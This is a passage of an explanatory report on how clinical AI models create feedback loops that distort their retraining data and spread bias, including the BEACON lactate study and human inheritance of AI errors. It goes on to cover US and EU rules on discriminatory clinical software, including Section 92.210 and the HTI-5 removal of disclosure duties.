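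Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, found that a model can also distort the data later used to retrain it by helping patients. Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of test results, and 80 of them would die without extra care. The model's alarm prompts that care, which saves 40 of the 80. The records now show only 40 deaths, so a model retrained on them estimates the risk for such patients at 40%. If the alarm sounds only above 50%, the next 100 patients with the pattern don't trigger it, and 80 of them die without the extra care.

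Vaid and colleagues simulated this with data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. After each retraining, they reset the threshold so that the model still flagged 90% of the patients who died, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag. In one set of simulations, average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when just 5% of correct alarms prevented a death. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 400 to 520.

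If 50% of correct alarms prevented a death, average specificity fell to 0.41, so a tenfold increase in lives saved caused less than a tenfold increase in damage. Most of the loss came in the first two or three retrainings, and then performance roughly stabilized. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that the loss of specificity ranged from 9% to 39% in the published version.

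One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, a hospital used a model that warned of kidney injury and later built a different model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If half of the first model's correct alarms worked, the data contained 185 fewer deaths, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

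Both teams tried to repair the data. Adam and colleagues got the best results by dropping every patient for whom the model had predicted death. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose care had changed because of a prediction, or flagging them for the new model, but neither fully restored performance. Both methods also require a record of which predictions doctors acted on, and hospitals often lack one. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that health systems start tracking this promptly.

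The main results of both simulations cover all patients together, so they don't show how retraining affects particular groups. But retraining could easily create a new difference between groups. Suppose that in the example above, staff respond to alarms more slowly for Black patients and save 20 of every 100 with the pattern instead of 40. The records would then show 60 deaths per 100 Black patients with the pattern and 40 per 100 White patients. A retrained model that could infer race would predict a higher risk of death for Black patients with the same test results, even though only their care had differed.

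### Five places where a decision can return

These loops strengthen different kinds of bias. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five types of loop by what the decision changes, and connect them to three of the biases that Suresh and Guttag named: representation bias, historical bias and measurement bias. Measurement bias means that the features or labels describe some groups less accurately than others.

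| Loop | What the decision changes | Bias it affects | Possible example in health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes back to be assessed | Representation | Patients stop coming after long waits in double-booked slots |
| Individual | The person's real condition | Historical | A patient who is refused extra care gets sicker |
| Feature | What the record shows about the person | Measurement | A doctor's "noncompliant" spreads through copied notes |
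| Model | Whose outcomes enter the training data | Representation | Only patients with a worrying oximeter reading get an arterial test |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | Measurement | A patient dies after a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment |

Pagan and colleagues mostly discuss loans, college admissions and online recommendations, and the medical examples are not from their work. The patrol software is a model loop in their scheme, because police record what they find only in the places they visit.

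The type of loop determines which remedy can work. Dropping some of the records, as Ensign and colleagues proposed, can counteract a model loop. It can't help with an individual loop, because the patient who was refused care really is sicker, and even an accurate record would show it. Several loops can also run at once. For example, a refused loan can affect a person's finances, credit score and willingness to apply again.

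### Test orders as a sign of danger

A trial in a working hospital has now made part of such a loop visible. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedLog, a system that records each time a medical AI model runs, what information it received, what it predicted and, where possible, what happened next. One trial was in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, Switzerland, where a model called BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Over 114 days, MedLog collected 223,840 records on 212 patients.

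An important feature in BEACON is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Among patients whose circulation was going to fail within the next eight hours, BEACON's average risk score was 0.18 if staff had measured lactate in the past two hours, but 0.01 if the last measurement was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have found the lower score reassuring, even though these patients were all about to deteriorate.

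Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so a recent test is itself a sign of danger in the training data. BEACON had partly learned to detect the doctors' concern instead of the patient's condition. Its developers checked for this problem before releasing the model and found only a small effect. But the check left out periods when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

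The alarms may in turn affect how often doctors test. Staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of new tests was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). If the alarms caused the extra tests, they create a feedback loop in which an alarm leads to a test and the new result keeps the score up, while a patient without an alarm goes untested and their score drifts down.

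The Bern data can't prove that last step, because a doctor may have noticed the patient getting worse just as the alarm went off and would have ordered the test anyway. Randomly withholding some alarms would settle the question, but few hospitals would agree to that for a model they trust. Varying how soon an alarm prompts a repeat test might be easier to justify.

A model like this would disadvantage any group that doctors test less often. BEACON predicted circulatory failure less well for women than for men, with an AUC of 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. The researchers did not report whether women had fewer tests, so something else may explain the gap. The gap also varied widely between 18-day periods, probably because each period included few patients.

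### People who keep a system's errors

A doctor who reviews each prediction could break the loop by rejecting the wrong ones. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how well this works in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with sudden breathing failure, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

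A fairly accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used, which should have exposed the fault when those parts had nothing to do with the disease. The images made little difference, and accuracy with the biased models was still 9.1 points below the starting level.

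People can keep making a system's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute gave volunteers a simulated medical task, sorting images of tissue samples by whether they showed an invented disease. Some had help from an AI system that consistently made the same kind of mistake. These volunteers made more of those mistakes than people working alone, and they continued to make them after the AI's advice stopped.

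If this happens in hospitals, clinicians could keep making a biased tool's errors after it is switched off. A developer who used their later diagnoses as labels would build those errors into the next tool, even if it came from another company and shared no code with the first. But the volunteers were learning an unfamiliar task with a made-up disease. An experienced pathologist can check the advice against other knowledge and might be harder to mislead.

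In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied how bias passes from people to AI and back. In one of their experiments, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They leaned slightly toward sad, choosing it 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants who saw the AI's judgments then leaned further toward sad.

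The effect was not as strong when people saw other people's judgments, partly because the AI had amplified the bias and partly because participants took its answers more seriously. They often underestimated how much it had influenced them. Stereotypes spread in a similar way. After people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of which showed White men, they were more likely to pick a White man as the probable manager. Accurate AI, however, improved people's judgments.

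### When a loop levels off or fades

Whether a bias grows depends on how much of it survives each round. Let b be the bias in one round's labels, in percentage points, and suppose a model trained on them multiplies that bias by m. Clinicians adopt a share a of the model's bias and otherwise keep their own, c. The bias in the next round's labels is then

next b = a·m·b + (1 − a)·c.

If a·m is less than 1, the bias settles at (1 − a)·c/(1 − a·m). For example, if clinicians start with a bias of 3 points (c = 3), the model magnifies it by half (m = 1.5) and clinicians adopt half of the result (a = 0.5), the bias levels off at 6 points, twice the original. If the model only copies the bias (m = 1), it stays at 3 points. If a·m is more than 1, the bias grows until something outside the formula stops it. The face-judging AI turned a bias of 3 points into 15, so m was about 5, and the loop would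 level off only if people adopted less than a fifth of the AI's bias.

Labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the prediction remove both a and c from the calculation. A biopsy, or a blood test that every patient gets, can provide such labels.

Feedback loops can also remove a bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends a video to 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, both groups liked the video equally, but the site started out underestimating the second group's interest. Each recommendation gave the site accurate data on what users clicked, and the underestimate disappeared. In another version, the second group was less interested in the video on average. Users who got no recommendation left the site, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was larger. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89.

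In the first version, the new data were accurate and included the people the site had misjudged. In the second, those people left, so their data could not correct the site's errors. An intermediate version learned only from users who had received a recommendation. Its errors vanished quickly for the more interested group but much later for the less interested group, because so few people in that group got the recommendation at first. A check would have found a large gap between the groups early on but almost none much later.

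Most of the evidence for these loops still comes from mathematics and simulation, including the Oakland studies, the radiotherapy example, both studies of retrained hospital models and the video website. The experiments with clinicians and volunteers tested real people's judgments, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Only the Bern study observed a model in routine care. No published study seems to have followed a hospital tool through the whole cycle, from a biased prediction to a changed decision, changed records and a more biased successor.

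One reason may be that many hospital models go years without retraining, so they can't learn from their own effects. They can still cause harm through the decisions they influence, as the radiotherapy model did before any retraining.

There is also little evidence on whether fairness methods keep working after repeated retraining. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found 24 studies that had tested this in simulations or on live users. All but two were about recommending items such as films, music or news, and more than half measured only performance, not fairness. A method that closes a gap in chest X-ray diagnoses today may therefore fail after a few updates. A hospital would need to measure the gap again after each update, on patients whose labels the model had not influenced.

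## Laws on discriminatory clinical software

A hospital could test a tool for gaps between groups after every update, but US law does not clearly require it to. One federal rule makes hospitals and other users responsible for discrimination that results from their tools. Another requires companies that sell medical record software to disclose how the software's predictive tools work, but only until December 28, 2026.

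### A duty on those who use the tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance, bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the ban. Section 92.210 of HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applies the ban to clinical tools.

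The rule covers hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money, the programs HHS runs itself, and the marketplaces where people buy insurance under the Act. HHS also began to count payments from Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' visits, as federal money, so the rule reaches doctors who receive no other federal funds. Section 92.210 gives all of them three duties:

- They must not discriminate through their use of tools that support clinical decisions.
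- They must make reasonable efforts to identify any such tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using it leads to discrimination.

The ban itself took effect on July 5, 2024. Hospitals had until May 1, 2025, to start identifying tools and reducing the risks.

The rule covers tools ranging from AI systems to paper flowcharts for deciding who gets scarce treatment in an emergency. It also covers software that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. It does not cover tools for billing, staffing or scheduling unless they affect clinical decisions. HHS asked the public whether to extend the rule to such tools, citing research that scheduling software can lead to rushed care for poorer patients.

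In judging whether an organization has made a reasonable effort to identify tools, HHS may consider the organization's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about the inputs or the risk of discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. HHS would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small clinic.

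HHS lets hospitals choose the remedy. A hospital that still uses the race-based kidney formula could switch to the equation without race. Others could monitor a tool's effects, train staff or write policies on its use. HHS expects the use of race to get closer scrutiny than the use of age, which more often has a sound medical purpose. A hospital might only have to show that a tool's use of age fits the clinical evidence.

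Hospitals don't have to search for tools that measure these traits only indirectly, as a zip code can measure race. HHS reasoned that there are too many possible indirect measures, though it advised caution with tools known to use them. Applied to the tools in earlier sections, the duties seem to work out like this:

| Tool | Protected traits among its inputs | Duty to identify it and reduce its risks |
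|---|---|---|
| Race-based kidney formula | Race, sex, age | Yes |
| Care-management score that predicts cost | Sex, age | Yes |
| Chest X-ray classifier that receives only the image | None directly | Probably not |
| Pulse oximeter | None | Probably not |
| Software that double-books likely no-shows | Varies | Probably not, as a scheduling tool |

The cost-based score qualifies only because its inputs included sex and age. Once a hospital has identified a tool, it has to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it, and the wording does not limit this duty to the traits among the inputs. Even without an input that measures race, the X-ray classifier can miss more disease in Black patients and may infer their race from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to it, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for the problem.

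### What remains in force

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule. According to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the ruling voids provisions only to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The notice does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions, and the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS announced at the same time that it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination based on race, color, national origin, age and disability, as well as the protections against sex discrimination that the ruling did not affect.

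HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints case by case and can start its own reviews. It used a similar approach during the COVID-19 pandemic, before section 92.210 existed, when it examined state guidelines for rationing care over concerns that some screened out disabled or older people without assessing them individually. Six states revised their guidelines, and the office gave states extensive technical help.

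Patients can challenge a written guideline more easily than software they don't know about. Many commenters on the 2024 rule wanted hospitals to tell patients which tools they use, because patients otherwise could not know about violations. HHS called this a good practice but declined to require it, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools.

### Discrimination without intent

Section 92.210's effect on biased software depends partly on what counts as discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black than White workers, and the company had not shown that they measured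 the ability to do the work.

A disparate impact case usually has three steps. First, the person or agency bringing it shows that a particular practice harms one group disproportionately. The organization can then show that the practice serves a legitimate need. If it does, the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need about as well. For the cost-based score, the label experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues would be strong evidence at the last step.

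Without this doctrine, someone has to prove intentional discrimination, which is easier when a formula openly includes race. When a tool doesn't, showing that a hospital knew about the unequal effects would probably not be enough. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of that harm.

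Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, arguing that it pushes organizations to make decisions by race to avoid unequal results. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs.

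When HHS wrote section 92.210, its Title VI regulation also barred practices with discriminatory effects, and the 2024 rule incorporated that regulation. In its June 2026 announcement, HHS promised to enforce the protections against race discrimination but did not mention disparate impact. The announcement therefore leaves open whether HHS would act against a hospital whose software had unintended unequal effects.

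Individuals may not be able to sue over clinical software that has a disparate impact. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue to enforce the disparate impact regulations under Title VI, and lower courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 allows such suits.

Critics of disparate impact doctrine are right that unequal results don't prove unfair treatment. When a disease is more common in one group, even a well-calibrated tool will generally have different error rates across groups. But a hospital whose tool produces unequal results should still win a disparate impact case if it has a sound medical reason for using the tool and no better alternative is available.

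The duties to identify tools and reduce their risks may now matter more, because a hospital can violate them by making no effort, even if it doesn't intend to discriminate. HHS would still have to decide whether the "risk of discrimination" that hospitals must reduce includes unintended effects.

### A duty of disclosure on those who make them

A hospital can't easily identify a tool's inputs unless the developer discloses them. In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, published a rule known as HTI-1 that required some developers to disclose this information. ONC certifies medical record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system use certified products.

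From January 2025, a company whose certified software included a predictive tool had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these facts, which include who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is for, its known risks, what data it learned from, how the developer tested it and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the developer had to explain in plain language whether the tool uses demographic data or information about patients' social circumstances. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did it.

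These requirements applied only to tools that the health record company itself supplied. A hospital that bought a score separately from another company might get none of this information.

ONC is now ending the requirements through *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5 that it published on October 28, 2026. The final rule is much narrower than the December 2025 proposal, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped 14. But it kept its plan to remove the requirements to disclose the 31 facts and manage risk.

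Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and three of its amendments on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's auditor. Nonalgorithmic gives December 28 as the end date for disclosure and risk management.

ONC argued in its proposal that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. It knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it. ONC also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared, that other companies selling health AI did not face the same requirement, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. It added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule.

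HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what disclosure alone cost.

A large majority of public comments opposed removing the disclosure requirement. Some commenters pointed out that the disclosures were read mainly by the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not by clinicians treating patients. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar argument in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). His office had been asking hospitals about biased software since August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on the seller's word that a tool was unbiased and could not see how it worked. Some had removed race from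 the data but did not report checking whether any bias remained.

Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called transparency important. This is good evidence that hospitals want information, but it doesn't show that they used the 31 facts. ONC's lack of evidence doesn't tell us much either, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when the agency proposed to remove it. Bonta acknowledged that some disclosures might be inadequate or misleading, but argued that ONC should improve them rather than remove the requirement.

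The strongest objection to dropping the HTI-1 disclosures is that hospitals keep the duty to identify tools that use traits such as race or sex but lose one of the main ways of doing it. In 2024 HHS chose not to make hospitals obtain information about a tool's data from developers, and explained that HTI-1 would help hospitals learn whether a tool used such traits. In 2026 ONC pointed to the nondiscrimination rule as a reason to drop the disclosures. The FDA can't fully make up for the lost disclosures, because many of the prediction tools in record software fall outside its review of medical devices.

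### A hospital that can't inspect its score

Suppose a hospital buys a score that ranks patients for extra nursing help after they go home. The developer won't reveal how the score works. It actually predicts cost, and it ranks Black patients below equally sick White patients.

The developer may have no duty to disclose anything. Section 1557 applies to the developer only if it is a covered organization, for example because it receives federal health money, and HTI-5 removes the disclosure requirement even for companies with certified software. The hospital is still responsible for how it uses the score. One commenter asked HHS to protect hospitals that use a tool as its developer intended, but HHS replied that a hospital's liability doesn't depend on the developer's.

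If the hospital has reason to believe that the score uses a trait such as sex or age, or should know that the score could discriminate, it should check public sources or ask the developer. HHS names medical journals and news reports as ways to learn of such risks, and doesn't expect the hospital to obtain the training data. The problem with cost-based scores has been public since 2019, so the hospital would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to ask.

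The best time for a hospital to ask for the 31 facts is before signing the contract, when the developer still wants the sale. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write them into the purchase agreement and require them again with every update. The hospital should also ask exactly what outcome this score predicts.

If the developer refuses, the hospital can still test the score on its own records. Suppose the hospital offers help to patients who score above 80. Staff can look at patients who scored between 70 and 80. These patients did not get the help, so the program can't have changed their outcomes. If 30% of the Black patients and 20% of the White patients in this group had an emergency admission within six months, that would suggest the score underestimates Black patients' needs.

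The test is useful only with enough patients. With 400 in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 4 to 16 points. With 40 in each group, it runs from −9 to 29, so a small clinic could run the test properly and still learn very little.

If the gap is real, the hospital could set a lower cutoff for Black patients, but that would treat patients differently by race and could bring a legal challenge. It would be safer to switch to a score that predicts illness, or to have nurses review every patient just below the cutoff. HHS would judge case by case whether the hospital had done enough.

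The hospital should also record how often staff overrule the score. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot program in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests. The figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. These figures don't compare groups of patients, but a hospital that broke down its own records by race, sex and age could see whose scores staff most often overruled.

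State law may prohibit more than the federal rules do. In 2025 Bonta's office advised that California law could prohibit denying people care based on predictions from past insurance claims, if those claims reflect poor access to care. It gave the same warning about double-booking patients when software predicts they are likely to miss an appointment, a practice that section 92.210 probably doesn't cover.

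### The European Union's data requirements

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places more of the responsibility on developers. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment or has certain other uses, such as emergency triage. Developers must train and test high-risk systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, and take steps to correct them. These requirements address a shortage of dark-skinned patients in the data better than they address a badly chosen label, since a record of costs can be free of errors and still be a poor measure of illness. The requirements do not yet apply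 to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2027, for these devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028, at the latest.
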